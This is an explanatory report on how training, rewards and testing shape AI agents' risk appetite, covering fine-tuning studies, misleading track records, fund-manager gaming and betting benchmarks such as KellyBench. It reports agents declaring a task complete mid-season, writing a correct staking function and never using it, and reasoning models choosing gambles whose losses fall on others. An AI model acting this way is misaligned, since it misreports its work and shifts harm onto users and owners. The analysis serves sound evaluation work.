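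*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* describes a third approach, in which the agent faces the same choice many times within one training episode and learns from the final result. Suppose an agent can hold cash or stake everything on a coin with the payoffs of the coin game. It should bet whenever the chance of tails is below 56% if it wants to maximise expected money, but only when the chance is below 44% if it wants to maximise growth. Agents trained one step at a time switched between betting and holding cash near the expected-money threshold in their game, while agents trained on long episodes switched near the growth threshold.

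This works partly because a limited number of long training episodes rarely includes the luckiest runs. The full stake still gives the highest true expected bankroll, however long the episodes are, so the approach is less dependable than changing the reward. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* notes that researchers have so far applied all three methods only to fairly simple environments.

### Training towards a chosen utility function

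A developer can also train the agent without using its trading results. They pick a utility function, use it to label the better option in choices between gambles, and train the agent to choose the same way. A lucky month then affects the training target only if the developer responds by changing the utility function.

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* compares two ways of doing this on six small models. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the labelled choice, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to make the labelled choice more likely relative to the rejected one. With logarithmic utility as the target, the models' choices matched it on 85% to 92% of new questions after DPO and 78% to 86% after supervised fine-tuning. The highest possible score was about 94%, because the labels included some randomness.

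The gambles in this experiment didn't specify a bankroll, so the models learned utility that was logarithmic in the prize, not in total wealth. With logarithmic utility over the prize alone, a fifty-fifty gamble between $100 and $200 is worth about $141, whereas a growth-maximiser with $10,000 in the bank would value it at nearly $150. A developer who wants a model to follow the Kelly rule would have to include the bankroll in every training question and vary it.

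The training carried over only partly to other tasks. With four options instead of two, agreement with logarithmic utility fell to between 73% and 79%, against a maximum of 86%. On a questionnaire about everyday risks, the models' answers changed most for financial risks and much less for health, ethical and social ones. Training a trading agent on lotteries may therefore not make it more careful about breaking rules.

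### From small gambles to large ones

Forethought's proposal to make AIs risk-averse depends on caution carrying over from small gambles to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* by training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes gambles and then offering it astronomically large ones. The model chose the safe option in about 2% of the large gambles before training, about 70% after supervised fine-tuning, and 52% after DPO. With activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity without changing its weights, the figure was 39%.

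Caution therefore carried over across 98 orders of magnitude, but as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, a model that takes the risky option 30% of the time is not a reliable safeguard.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described a risk-averse preference to the model instead of showing it labelled choices. They wrote short first-person texts with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and included Forethought's utility function with α = 0.01. An agent with this function values a 50% chance of $100 at about $38. The researchers put the text in the prompt of one copy of the model, then trained a second copy to answer as the first would, without the text. The training questions were open-ended, with no menus of numbered gambles.

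All four models in the experiment followed the text when it was in the prompt, but training worked much better for the two Gemma models than for the two Qwen models. The Gemma models didn't change much until they had trained on about two million tokens of text, so a developer who stopped early might have concluded that the method didn't work. Statements about what the model is like worked better than rules for particular situations, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

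Dhoot and colleagues also changed the format of the questions, for instance by hiding the decision inside a larger task or asking for a tool call. On these questions, the best Qwen models trained on the text made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for Qwen models trained on labelled choices. With Gemma, however, labelled choices worked as well or better.

When models trained on labelled choices had to divide a budget freely instead of choosing from a menu, they often put the whole budget into the gamble. Their training was meant to do the opposite, and this behaviour would be disastrous in an agent that sets its own stakes. The larger Gemma model trained on the text was too cautious, and turned down every one of a set of favourable gambles close to the point of indifference. All four models also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards to later ones,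 which was unintended. A developer should test a retrained agent in the format it will actually use, and check for changes in traits other than risk appetite.

The size of the gambles in the test also affects how cautious a model is, even if nobody has retrained it in this way. Mikaelson and colleagues measured the risk premium, the share of a gamble's expected value that a model gives up to avoid the risk, for gambles worth from $10 to $10 million. As the gambles grew, the premium rose from about 5% to 15% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 and had a premium of about 8% at $10 million. Two smaller open-weight models stayed close to risk-neutral at every size. An agent that handles a small account boldly may therefore become more cautious as the account grows, which would change its results even if nobody had adjusted it.

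Training for other purposes can also shift an agent's risk appetite. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) found across 50 models that training models to be harmless, helpful and honest makes them more risk-averse. A 10% higher ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% lower risk appetite, and prompts didn't remove the effect. A tuner who switches to a new version of a model should measure its risk appetite again before reusing the old version's settings.

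The direction in which results or training push an agent depends on the update rule:

| Update rule | Effect on risk appetite |
|---|---|
| Give up an action once its record turns negative | Lowers it, often too far |
| ε-greedy | Lowers it, and more so with less exploration |
| ε-greedy with rewards divided by the square root of the choice probability | Neutral for two actions with enough exploration |
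| ε-greedy with rewards divided by the full choice probability | Raises it |
| ε-greedy with a large enough optimism bonus | Neutral between actions with equal averages |
| A language model resets its own bet after each result | Raised it after both wins and losses in slot-machine tests |
| Reinforcement learning on raw gains | Raises it towards the full stake in a favourable multiplicative game |
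| Reinforcement learning on changes in log bankroll | Moves it towards the Kelly stake for the odds in training |
| Reinforcement learning on a learned transformation | Moves it towards the stake with the highest growth rate, if the transformation is right |
| Fine-tuning on choices labelled by a utility function | Moves it towards the target, less reliably in new formats |
| Training on a description of a risk-averse character | Lowers it, by an amount that depends on the model |
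| Training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty | Lowers it |

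## Reading a record in which large losses are rare or missing

An update rule can respond only to the losses in its record. Large losses may be missing because they are rare, come later, or fall on someone other than the agent.

### Two mirror-image strategies

Suppose 1,000 agents use a strategy that gains 1 unit in 99% of trials and loses 150 units in the other 1%, for an average loss of 0.51 units per trial. Another 1,000 agents use the opposite strategy, which loses 1 unit in 99% of trials and gains 150 units in the other 1%, for an average gain of 0.51 units per trial.

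After 100 trials, about 366 agents with the bad strategy still have perfect records, and about 366 with the good strategy have lost every trial. If a tuner promotes the agents with perfect records and shuts down those that have never won, only agents with the bad strategy will be promoted and only agents with the good one will be shut down.

Reviewing the agents earlier makes this worse. After 20 trials, a tuner who closes every agent that is behind will remove about 818 users of the good strategy and 182 users of the bad one. Longer records help, but some agents still mislead after 1,000 trials:

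| Trials | Agents that have not met the rare event | Bad strategy in profit, or good strategy at a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 82% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 300 | 5% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 13% |
| 3,000 | practically none | 2% |

Which strategy looks better also depends on how the agents are ranked. After 100 trials, the top 264 or so agents by total profit all use the good strategy, because each has had at least two large gains. Ranking by the share of winning trials puts the bad strategy first, however long the agents run.

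A long string of losses is not evidence of a large gain to come, though. *LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on trading options, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of another asset. In one task the options expired the same day, and every model lost money in more than half of its 102 sessions. Three models had slightly positive average returns, but these came from a handful of sessions. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, averaged a gain of 0.14% per session with a median loss of 3.2%. The 95% interval for its average ran from −1.2% to 1.6%, so its record fits a good strategy and a bad one about equally well. Under more realistic trading costs, none of the three averages stayed positive.

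### What a clean record rules out

If a large loss has probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper bound on p at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a large loss | Upper bound on its chance per trial |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

For more than about 20 trials, 3 ÷ n is a good approximation.

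The strategy that gains 1 or loses 150 breaks even if the chance of a loss is 1 in 151, or 0.66%. A hundred trials without a loss can't rule out a 3% chance, at which the strategy would lose about 3.5 per trial on average. The tuner would need about 450 trials without a loss to conclude that the strategy doesn't lose money on average. If the possible loss were 1,000 instead of 150, the tuner would need about 3,000. These trials put a limit only on how often a loss happens, so the tuner has to work out its possible size from the agent's positions.

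The bound is too low for an agent that the tuner picked from 1,000 because of its perfect record. Replacing 0.05 with 0.05 ÷ 1,000 corrects for this and gives a bound of 9.4% for 100 trials.

Dependent trials weaken the bound much more. Suppose an agent makes 20 trades a week for five weeks, and a market crash would hit every trade open that week. The record then contains five trials for crashes, not 100, and the upper bound on the chance of a crash is 45% per week. A hundred copies of the agent trading through the same week provide only one trial, for which the bound is 95%. Most real records are somewhere between full dependence and independence, and a record from a calm market provides little evidence about a turbulent one. The tuner should therefore count separate periods of market stress as well as trades.

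### How an unskilled manager can look skilled

Investors who choose between fund managers have the same difficulty. A hedge-fund manager typically receives about 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of its profits above some benchmark, and doesn't have to tell investors how the fund made its money. Foster and Young (2007) proved in *The Hedge Fund Game* that a manager with no skill can match a skilled manager's returns for a long time.

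Suppose the unskilled manager has a fund of 100 and wants to report a gain of 10% above the safe interest rate. Leaving out interest, the method works like this:

1. The manager sells 110 options, each of which pays its buyer 1 if a share index falls below a certain level. The manager picks the level so that each option sells for one-eleventh of 1, or about 0.09.
2. The sale brings in 10, so the fund now holds 110, just enough to pay every buyer.
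3. If the index stays above the level, the manager keeps the 110 and reports a 10% gain. If it falls below, the buyers take everything.

If the price is fair, the manager keeps the money with a probability of at least 1 ÷ 1.1, or 91%. An unskilled manager can produce any chosen series of gains with a probability of at least 1 divided by the factor by which those gains multiply the fund. Ten years of 10% gains multiply it by 2.59, so the probability of producing that record is at least 38.6%.

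In Foster and Young's example, the fund starts with $100 million. Over ten years, the unskilled manager can expect to earn more than $40 million in fees, compared with more than $80 million for a manager who really can beat the safe rate by 10% every year.

Foster and Young show that the usual reforms don't solve this. Paying bonuses only when the fund passes its previous peak makes no difference, because the imitator's fund rises every year until it fails. If investors postpone the bonus until the end of the ten years, its expected value is still about $43 million. Requiring managers to put their own money into the fund doesn't change the ratio between what unskilled and skilled managers can expect to earn.

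A penalty large enough to keep out unskilled managers also keeps out skilled ones. Suppose a manager must deposit 10 and loses it if the fund fails. A skilled manager could invest that 10 privately and gain 15.9 over the ten years, so will run the fund only for a fee above 15.9. An unskilled manager has a 38.6% chance of earning the fee and a 61.4% chance of losing the 10, so also comes out ahead on average at any fee above 15.9. Kou (2015) replied that this result can change if investors can withdraw as soon as losses reach a set boundary and the manager's own deposit covers losses, with both conditions in place. The boundary helps only if losses build up slowly enough for investors to get out.

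A developer who rewards an AI agent for profit alone is in much the same position as these investors. Foster and Young point out that it makes little difference to investors whether a manager is deceiving them or sincerely believes in the strategy. Training on profit could likewise favour agents that sell this kind of insurance, even if no agent intends to hide a risk.

The developer has two advantages over the investors. Foster and Young's result applies when investors don't know the manager's strategy, while a developer can usually inspect every position an agent takes. An AI agent also has no better use for the money a deposit would tie up, so the developer can make the penalty for failure in training as large as necessary. But the agent won't learn from the penalty unless failures occur in training. It will soon encounter a failure that happens once in eleven periods, but may not encounter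 one that happens once in 10,000.

Rewarding the top earner can fail even when every agent is skilled. In an example from *On the Failures of Bonus Plans* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2018), an investor promises extra money to whichever of two firms earns more. Each firm can buy a bond that always pays 5%, or one that pays 5.1% with 60% probability and nothing otherwise, for an average of 3.06%. Both firms choose the second bond because it beats the first 60% of the time. The investor can prevent this by dividing the money in proportion to the difference in earnings, so that a narrow win brings little. But the investor must know the range of possible earnings to do this, and Lagziel and Lehrer prove that no single rule based on results works in every market.

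### Scores that are harder to game

Many investors rank funds by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation of the returns. A record of small, equal gains has an infinite ratio. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) works out which strategies achieve the highest ratio without any skill. These strategies give up the chance of very large gains and accept a risk of very large losses, for example by selling insurance against market crashes. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in a hedge fund that had claimed the industry's highest Sharpe ratio, apparently achieved partly in this way.

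The Sharpe ratio can also make excellent strategies look ordinary. Goetzmann and colleagues imagined analysts who always knew which half of the companies in each industry would do better over the coming year. A fund that followed their advice would never have had a losing year, but its ratio would have been only 4.26, because the ratio counts year-to-year variation in gains as risk.

An agent can also raise its Sharpe ratio by changing its risk appetite during the review period. Cvitanić, Lazrak and Wang (2007) found that strategies maximising the ratio tend to take more risk after a bad start and less after a good one. An agent trained on its quarterly Sharpe ratio might learn to do the same.

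Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures*, looked for a score that a manager can't raise without real information or skill. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, gives their formula:

score = log(average of growth^(1 − ρ)) ÷ ((1 − ρ) × Δt)

Here growth is (1 + return) ÷ (1 + safe return) for each period, Δt is the period's length, and ρ is the degree of risk aversion, usually between 2 and 4. As ρ approaches 1, the score approaches the growth rate above the safe return. Higher values of ρ give large losses more weight than the growth rate does.

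The formula adds up separate contributions from each period, so an agent can't improve its score by adjusting its risk to earlier results. It also gives each extra unit of gain less weight than the one before, so adding leverage or pointless risk doesn't raise the score.

The next table shows both scores for the mirror-image strategies. Each agent trades in proportion to its bankroll, so the small result is 0.05% of the bankroll and the large one is 7.5%. The safe return is zero and ρ is 3.

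| Record of 100 trials | Average return | Sharpe ratio | Manipulation-proof score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad strategy, no large loss | 0.050% | infinite | 0.050% |
| Bad strategy, one large loss | −0.026% | −0.034 | −0.035% |
| Good strategy, one large gain | 0.026% | 0.034 | 0.018% |
| Good strategy, no large gain | −0.050% | minus infinity | −0.050% |

The manipulation-proof score penalizes a large loss more heavily than the average return does, but only after the loss has happened, so the bad strategy's perfect record still ranks first. A tuner can correct for this by adding to every record one imaginary loss, equal to the worst the agent's positions could have produced. Adding a 7.5% loss lowers the perfect record's score to −0.034%.

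Rácz also describes a warning sign called the doubt ratio, which estimates how risk-averse an investor would have to be to choose the fund's strategy. It is roughly

2 × average excess return ÷ variance + 1

An agent that stakes the Kelly amount on an even-money trade with a 55% chance of winning has a doubt ratio of about 3. In a study of 1,710 hedge funds that Rácz cites, 34 had ratios above 150, and other statistical tests flagged about 80% of those as suspicious. A perfect record of small gains has an infinite doubt ratio. An agent that stakes very little will also have a high ratio, so a high value is a reason for the tuner to inspect the positions, not proof of hidden risk.

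### Losses that someone else pays

An agent's record can omit losses that fall on someone else or come after a review. If an agent has 10 in its account and loses 100 on borrowed money, the account shows a loss of 10, and the lender or the owner has to cover the other 90. An agent that sells three-month options and is reviewed monthly can be praised for the income before any option has expired. A shop agent that sells spoiled food records a sale, while the customer bears the harm.

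In economics, limited liability means that one party's losses stop at a fixed amount and others bear the rest. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies how limited liability changes an agent's choices, using a model called a survival bandit. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards. In the survival version, the rewards also change a budget, and the agent must stop when the budget reaches zero.

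If the budget is b and the reward is R, the agent counts only

the larger of R and −b

A loss greater than the budget therefore counts only as a loss of the whole budget. The value of an action is the average reward, with losses capped this way, plus the expected value of the rounds that follow if the agent survives. The cap encourages gambling because the agent ignores part of its worst losses, but the value of later rounds encourages caution because an agent that runs out of budget earns nothing more.

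Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate this with an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. If it falls to zero, the user leaves. A satisfied user adds 10, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one takes away 20, and a very dissatisfied one takes away 100. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer, or give an extremely detailed one. Suppose it has a budget of 10 and one round left:

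| Action | Possible rewards | True average | Average the agent counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant counts both −20 and −100 as −10, so it values the moderate answer at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 and the detailed one at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. It chooses the detailed answer, although the moderate one is better for the user. With one round left, it makes this mistake at any budget below 50.

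A tuner who averages the budget changes over many such rounds will also get 8 and 9. The error can therefore occur even if the agent doesn't plan around its limited liability, because an update rule that learns from the account balance will favour the same action.

### When the agent becomes bold or cautious

The agent in this model has no built-in taste for risk. It simply maximises its total counted reward, and its behaviour depends on the budget and the number of rounds left:

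| Budget | Rounds left | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Few | Risk-seeking, because the agent ignores how bad its worst losses are |
| Low | Many | Risk-averse, because running out would cost it many later rewards |
| High | Any number | Risk-neutral |

A budget that could cover the largest possible loss in every remaining round is always large enough for risk neutrality, though a smaller budget may be enough.

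Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave a small game to five language models. The player starts with $1 and chooses between a silver coin that always pays $1 and a gold coin that wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The game ends if the player runs out of money. Over three rounds, starting with gold gives an average final balance of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. But half the time, a player who starts with gold loses $10 while holding only $1, so someone else would have to cover the remaining $9.

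With three rounds to play, the three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold when they had time to think and silver when prompted to answer quickly. The two models without extended reasoning chose silver. With ten rounds to play, all five chose silver. This was an informal test of models from 2024 and 2025, but it suggests that better reasoning can make an agent more willing to exploit limited liability.

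Operators who try to be careful may create the conditions for risk-seeking. A small account and a short trial limit what an unproven agent can lose, but they also give it a low budget and few rounds. If the operator doesn't count losses beyond the account, an agent that gambles will look better in the trial than it should.

### Changing what the agent counts

A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem in this model. If the operator changes the penalty for a very dissatisfied user from −100 to −1,000, an assistant with a budget of 10 still counts it as −10.

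Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose rewarding a safer action instead. This is sure to work only if the safer action and the dangerous one have no outcomes in common. Asking for more detail is the only action that leads to a neutral user, so with one round left, a bonus of more than 8 for that outcome makes the assistant ask instead of giving the detailed answer. It still won't give the moderate answer, which is the best one. The moderate and detailed answers both usually satisfy the user, but the detailed answer does so slightly more often, so a bonus for satisfaction helps it slightly more. The operator could get the moderate answer by rewarding the assistant when users are dissatisfied, but nobody would want to train an assistant that way.

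The second remedy is a longer planning horizon. The number of extra rounds needed before the agent prefers a safer action is roughly proportional to

expected reward ÷ difference in the chance of surviving a round

For the assistant, this is 9 ÷ 0.05 = 180. In the researchers' calculations, the agent stopped choosing the risky action at a horizon between 100 and 200 rounds. If two actions differ in survival by only 0.1% per round, the horizon may need to be thousands of rounds. A long horizon can also make an agent with a low budget too cautious, so the assistant keeps asking questions when it should answer.

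The model assumes that the agent ignores losses beyond its budget and knows all the probabilities. A developer who controls the training reward can change the first assumption by recording the full loss even when it exceeds the account. The assistant would then compare 7 with 4.5 in its last round and choose the moderate answer. For a trading agent, the recorded loss must include debts to lenders and the cost of closing open positions. Harm to customers is harder to include, because the developer may not learn of it until long after the agent has received its reward.

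## Testing the agent before it handles real stakes

An operator can learn how an agent bets by running it many times in a simulation, where no real money is at risk. The test report should begin with the number of runs started, including any that crashed, stalled or refused to play, since omitting those makes the agent look better than it is. It should give the median final bankroll and the spread around it, because one lucky run can raise the average. It should also give the share of runs that ended in ruin, the threshold that counts as ruin, and the largest drawdown in each run. It should include the stakes the agent actually placed, which may differ from those in its code or plan.

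### A season of simulated betting

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models by having them bet on the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League. Each model played the season five times, starting with £220 and betting over 120 matchdays. On each matchday, the agent sees the fixtures and real bookmakers' odds from just before kick-off. It can write and run code to forecast the results, then bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or more or fewer than 2.5 goals. The simulation settles the bets from the real scores and gives the agent new match and player statistics. The agent must place at least one bet per matchday, but a penny is enough.

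The reward for each matchday is the change in the logarithm of the bankroll, so the agent's task is to maximise its growth rate.

All five models lost money on average. Only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit, and 6 lost everything. The main results give averages and extremes, but the notes on individual runs are detailed enough to work out most of the medians:

| Model | Average return | Median return | Best run | Worst run | Runs ruined |
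|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | between −4% and −20% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | −13.8% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | about −52% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | −100% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | about −89% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 |

Gemini's average is well above its median because one run gained a third, while three of the other four lost everything.

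The number of ruined runs depends on how ruin is defined. Grady and colleagues count only runs that reached zero, but two of Kimi's other runs ended with about £40 and £25. An operator who treats an 80% loss as ruin would count eight ruined runs instead of six.

The most profitable run in the test shows why drawdown matters. GPT-5.4 staked 8% of its bankroll at a time and at one point had £496, more than double its starting money. It then lost ten bets in a row, and recovered with the help of an £8.64 bet at odds of 10 on a match between Arsenal and Aston Villa. If that stake was also 8% of the bankroll, the agent had only about £108 left when it placed the bet, a drawdown of 78%. In that case, an operator who withdraws agents after a 50% drawdown would have ended the run before it recovered.

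The 25 runs also leave out some failures. An earlier version of the test included Arcee's Trinity and Grok 4.20, with three runs each. Trinity placed no bets in two of its runs. Grok declared the task complete mid-season in two runs and went broke in the other, although it had won a season of the Alpha Arena trading contest. Grady and colleagues report these failures but exclude both models from the main results because they struggled to finish the season. Someone deciding whether to deploy Grok would need to know about those runs.

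### Bad forecasts and bad stakes

On the bets they placed, all five models made worse forecasts than the bookmakers' odds, as measured by log loss. Log loss is the average, over many forecasts, of minus the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. The models' log loss was higher than the bookmakers' by 0.016 for both GPT-5.4 and Claude, 0.054 for GLM-5, 0.068 for Gemini and 0.080 for Kimi.

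Suppose the odds are fair and an agent divides its whole bankroll among the possible results in proportion to its own probabilities. Its growth rate per bet is then

market's log loss − agent's log loss

An agent with a gap of 0.016 loses about 1.6% per bet, and one with a gap of 0.080 loses about 8%. The models usually risked only part of their bankrolls, so they lost money more slowly than this. GPT-5.4 and Claude had the same gap, but GPT-5.4 averaged 115 bets per season and Claude averaged 202, which may explain some of the difference in their returns.

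In one of Claude's runs, a bad forecast led to a bad stake. On the first matchday, the agent gave Burnley, a newly promoted team, a 40% chance of beating Manchester City, the reigning champions, while the odds implied 12.5%. Full Kelly would have staked about 32% of the bankroll on Burnley, and the agent's quarter-Kelly rule reduced the bet to £17. The agent also bet £6 on a draw and £5 on fewer than three goals. City won 3–0, and the agent lost 13% of its bankroll on one match. Fractional Kelly gave it little protection because the true Kelly stake on Burnley was probably zero.

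The same agent then rebuilt its forecasting model to combine its own estimates with the probabilities implied by the odds, and its bankroll recovered from £135 to £219. Combining the two can help because a forecast that is worse than the market's can still add useful information to it. Bill Benter, who bet on Hong Kong horse races with a computer model, had used the same approach.

Other losses came from the staking. In nine runs the agent had no principled way of setting stakes, and in seven it wrote code for the Kelly rule but never used it when betting. Kimi, for example, wrote a correct function for staking a quarter of the Kelly amount, so a reviewer who read only that function would have found nothing wrong. It then sent about fifty malformed commands in a row and never ran its forecasting script. The agent was about 16% ahead when one garbled command bet £251, or 98% of its bankroll,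 on Burnley against Luton, and the run ended in bankruptcy.

Even the profitable Gemini run had a staking error. Its code calculated every stake from a fixed £200 instead of the current bankroll, so its winnings didn't compound. Another Gemini run staked 38% of its bankroll across thirteen simultaneous bets on the second matchday and later went broke.

A tester can separate the two causes by replaying the log, because in this simulation the agent's bets don't affect the odds or the scores. Replaying every bet with the same small stake shows whether the agent chose good bets. Recalculating the stakes from its recorded probabilities with a working Kelly function shows how much the staking errors cost.

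### Runs that adapted

Runs in which the agent kept adapting lost 11.1% on average, compared with 49.6% for partly adaptive runs and 70.0% for runs that never changed. Grady and colleagues classified the runs by what the agents had done instead of assigning some agents to adapt, so the results are weaker evidence for adapting than the gap suggests.

The better models also adapted more. GPT-5.4 changed its strategy in all five runs, while Kimi, which often couldn't format its commands, hardly adapted at all. An agent that goes broke early has less time to adapt. The classification is somewhat unclear, since the paper lists seven runs that never refitted their forecasting model but elsewhere calls them the majority.

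Comparing runs of the same model removes some of these problems, and the results are then mixed:

- Gemini retrained its forecasts every day in one run, which gained 33.7%. Its other four runs lost 91% on average.
- Claude's best run, which gained 21.5%, used the same method all season. The run that rebuilt its forecasts after the Burnley bet ended 0.3% down.
- GLM-5 retrained after every matchday in a run that lost 29.7%. Its best run lost 14.3% without correcting the forecasting errors the agent had identified.
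- GPT-5.4's worst run, which lost 32.9%, kept a running score for four betting rules and switched to whichever had earned the most.

The last of these is closest to tuning an agent from its results. If none of the four rules has an edge, the agent is only following the one that has been luckiest. Retraining a forecast is different because every match gives some information about the teams, whether or not the agent bet on it. The agent's profit comes from far fewer events and depends heavily on luck.

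After several drawdowns, one Claude run cut its stakes from 25% to 15% of the Kelly amount. Whatever the reason for the change, it would have reduced the agent's expected losses if the agent had no edge, but given up more than a third of its growth if it had one. The cut may not have changed many bets, because minimum stakes of £2 to £5 mostly determined how much Claude bet.

A tester could find out whether adapting helps by saving an agent's complete state at the moment of a drawdown and restarting it many times from there. Half the copies could change their stakes, and the other half would keep them fixed. The tester would need to repeat this with different seasons and at different points in each.

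### The margin and the season

The bookmakers' margin makes *KellyBench* hard to beat. The probabilities implied by the odds add up to about 105.3%, so an agent with no skill loses about 5% of each stake on average. If it placed 115 bets, each worth 5% of its current bankroll, it would finish about 25% down on average.

An agent that bet a penny on every matchday would lose at most £1.20, and would do better than all five models did on average. GPT-5.4 came close to this strategy in one run. It found that its forecasts were slightly less accurate than the market's, with a log loss of 0.974 against 0.971, and bet pennies on 60% of matchdays. This was a good decision, but it shows that a ranking by return partly measures how little an agent bets. To test whether an agent can also use an edge, a tester should include some bets where it has one, such as bets on a coin with a known bias.

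It is unclear how much of an edge was available in this season. Grady and colleagues gave a person with two years' experience of football modelling a week to build a strategy, which gained 5.1% from 39 bets. The strategy's own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money, so one profitable season is weak evidence of an edge. A deep-learning researcher with no betting experience lost 4.3%.

The agent's instructions also affected the results. Grady and colleagues had experts write a 52-point checklist for judging betting strategies. Claude's average return over three runs was −0.7% when it could read the checklist. A library of more than thirty research papers didn't improve its results. Testers should therefore give the model the same prompt and tools it will have in use, and repeat the test if either changes.

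All 25 runs used the same unusual season, which had 3.28 goals per match, compared with a historical average of 2.67, and 82 draws instead of the usual 97. An agent that overestimated the chance of a draw would have been hurt in every run, and in 22 of the runs the agents misjudged draws or unlikely winners. A model's five runs show how much its strategy varies between attempts, but not how it would do in other seasons. The researchers also simulated 50,000 seasons for Claude by resampling its daily returns, and about a third made a profit. Those returns all came from the same matches, so the simulations can't show how Claude would do in a different season.

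GPT-5.4 and Claude were not ruined in any of their five runs, but even if the runs were independent, this would be compatible with a chance of ruin of up to 45%. Showing that the chance is below 5% would take 59 independent runs without ruin, which would cost about $118,000 at about $2,000 per run for a model like GPT-5.4. It would also take 59 different seasons, more than the Premier League has played.

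The models may also have remembered some of the scores, because the season ended before their training data did. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote that it knew Manchester City had beaten Burnley 3–0, but it followed its forecasting model, as instructed. Memory would normally improve an agent's results, so it probably doesn't explain the losses. Memory would be a more serious concern if an agent had made a large profit on past data.

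An agent's own backtest can be even less reliable. Claude's most profitable run began with a backtest that showed a 9,858% return because information about the outcomes had leaked into the forecasts. The agent bet cautiously, so the mistake did little harm.

Newer models have also lost money in a different kind of test. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, released in early December 2026, AI agents start businesses and run them with real money. One shop lost $95 without selling anything, and a business selling funeral programmes lost $503 on two sales. The AI-written summaries in SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026) describe a 77-hour trial in which all 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra reportedly lost the least, $89 on average, by avoiding advertising and sales, while Claude Fable 5.2 lost $203. The least active agents also lost the least in the penny bets. Three days is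 too short to judge a business that has to pay for advertising before its customers arrive.

### From small stakes to large ones

*KellyBench* presents its results as if each agent had started with £100,000, but the agents actually had £220. It assumes that an agent with £100,000 would have staked the same percentages of its money. Most operators make a similar assumption when they test an agent with a small account and then give it a larger one.

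The dollar gambles in Mikaelson and colleagues' study suggest that this assumption is unsafe. Each gamble had an equal chance of paying 50% more or 50% less than its expected value. As the expected value rose from $10 to $10 million, four leading models became more cautious, while two open-weight models stayed close to risk-neutral. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% of the expected value to avoid the risk at $10 and about 24% at $10 million. At the largest size, it would accept about $7.6 million for certain instead of a gamble that paid $5 million or $15 million. This change isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone with $1 million who wanted to maximise the growth of their wealth would give up almost nothing at the smallest size and about 12% at the largest. But a tester who used only small gambles would not detect the change.

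Repeating a small test doesn't show how an agent will behave when the stakes are larger. In a separate experiment with a gamble worth 10 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol switched from the gamble to the sure amount at almost exactly the same point every time. Rewording the question in 37 ways and adding irrelevant or unimportant information in 31 others had almost no effect. Yet the same model became more cautious as the dollar amounts grew. Opus 5 was less steady, and its switching point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time.

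Risk appetite can also depend on whose money is at stake and on the setting. Kimi K3 switched to the sure amount at about 9.6 tokens when playing for itself and about 7.8 when playing for a person, while GPT-5.6 Sol switched at about 9.5 in both cases. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini were close to risk-neutral in nearly all of 13 realistic scenarios, but were strongly risk-averse when choosing investments for teachers' pensions. The pension scenario is the one most like managing a client's account, and a test with tokens would not have predicted the models' caution there.

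*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) seems to point the other way. The researchers gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone through uncertain wind, judging how urgently patients needed care, and dividing money among investments. Participants rated the danger of each situation from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted their decisions into five levels from cautious to bold. They then estimated how bold each model was at every level of perceived danger and averaged the results, which separates a tolerance for risk from a failure to recognize it.

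Five of the six models ranked in the same order from cautious to bold in all three tasks. The exception was Grok 4, which was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. Leaving out a model after seeing the results makes the agreement look better, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. If all three rankings were random, a tester who could choose which model to remove would find the other five in the same order at most about once in 2,400 attempts.

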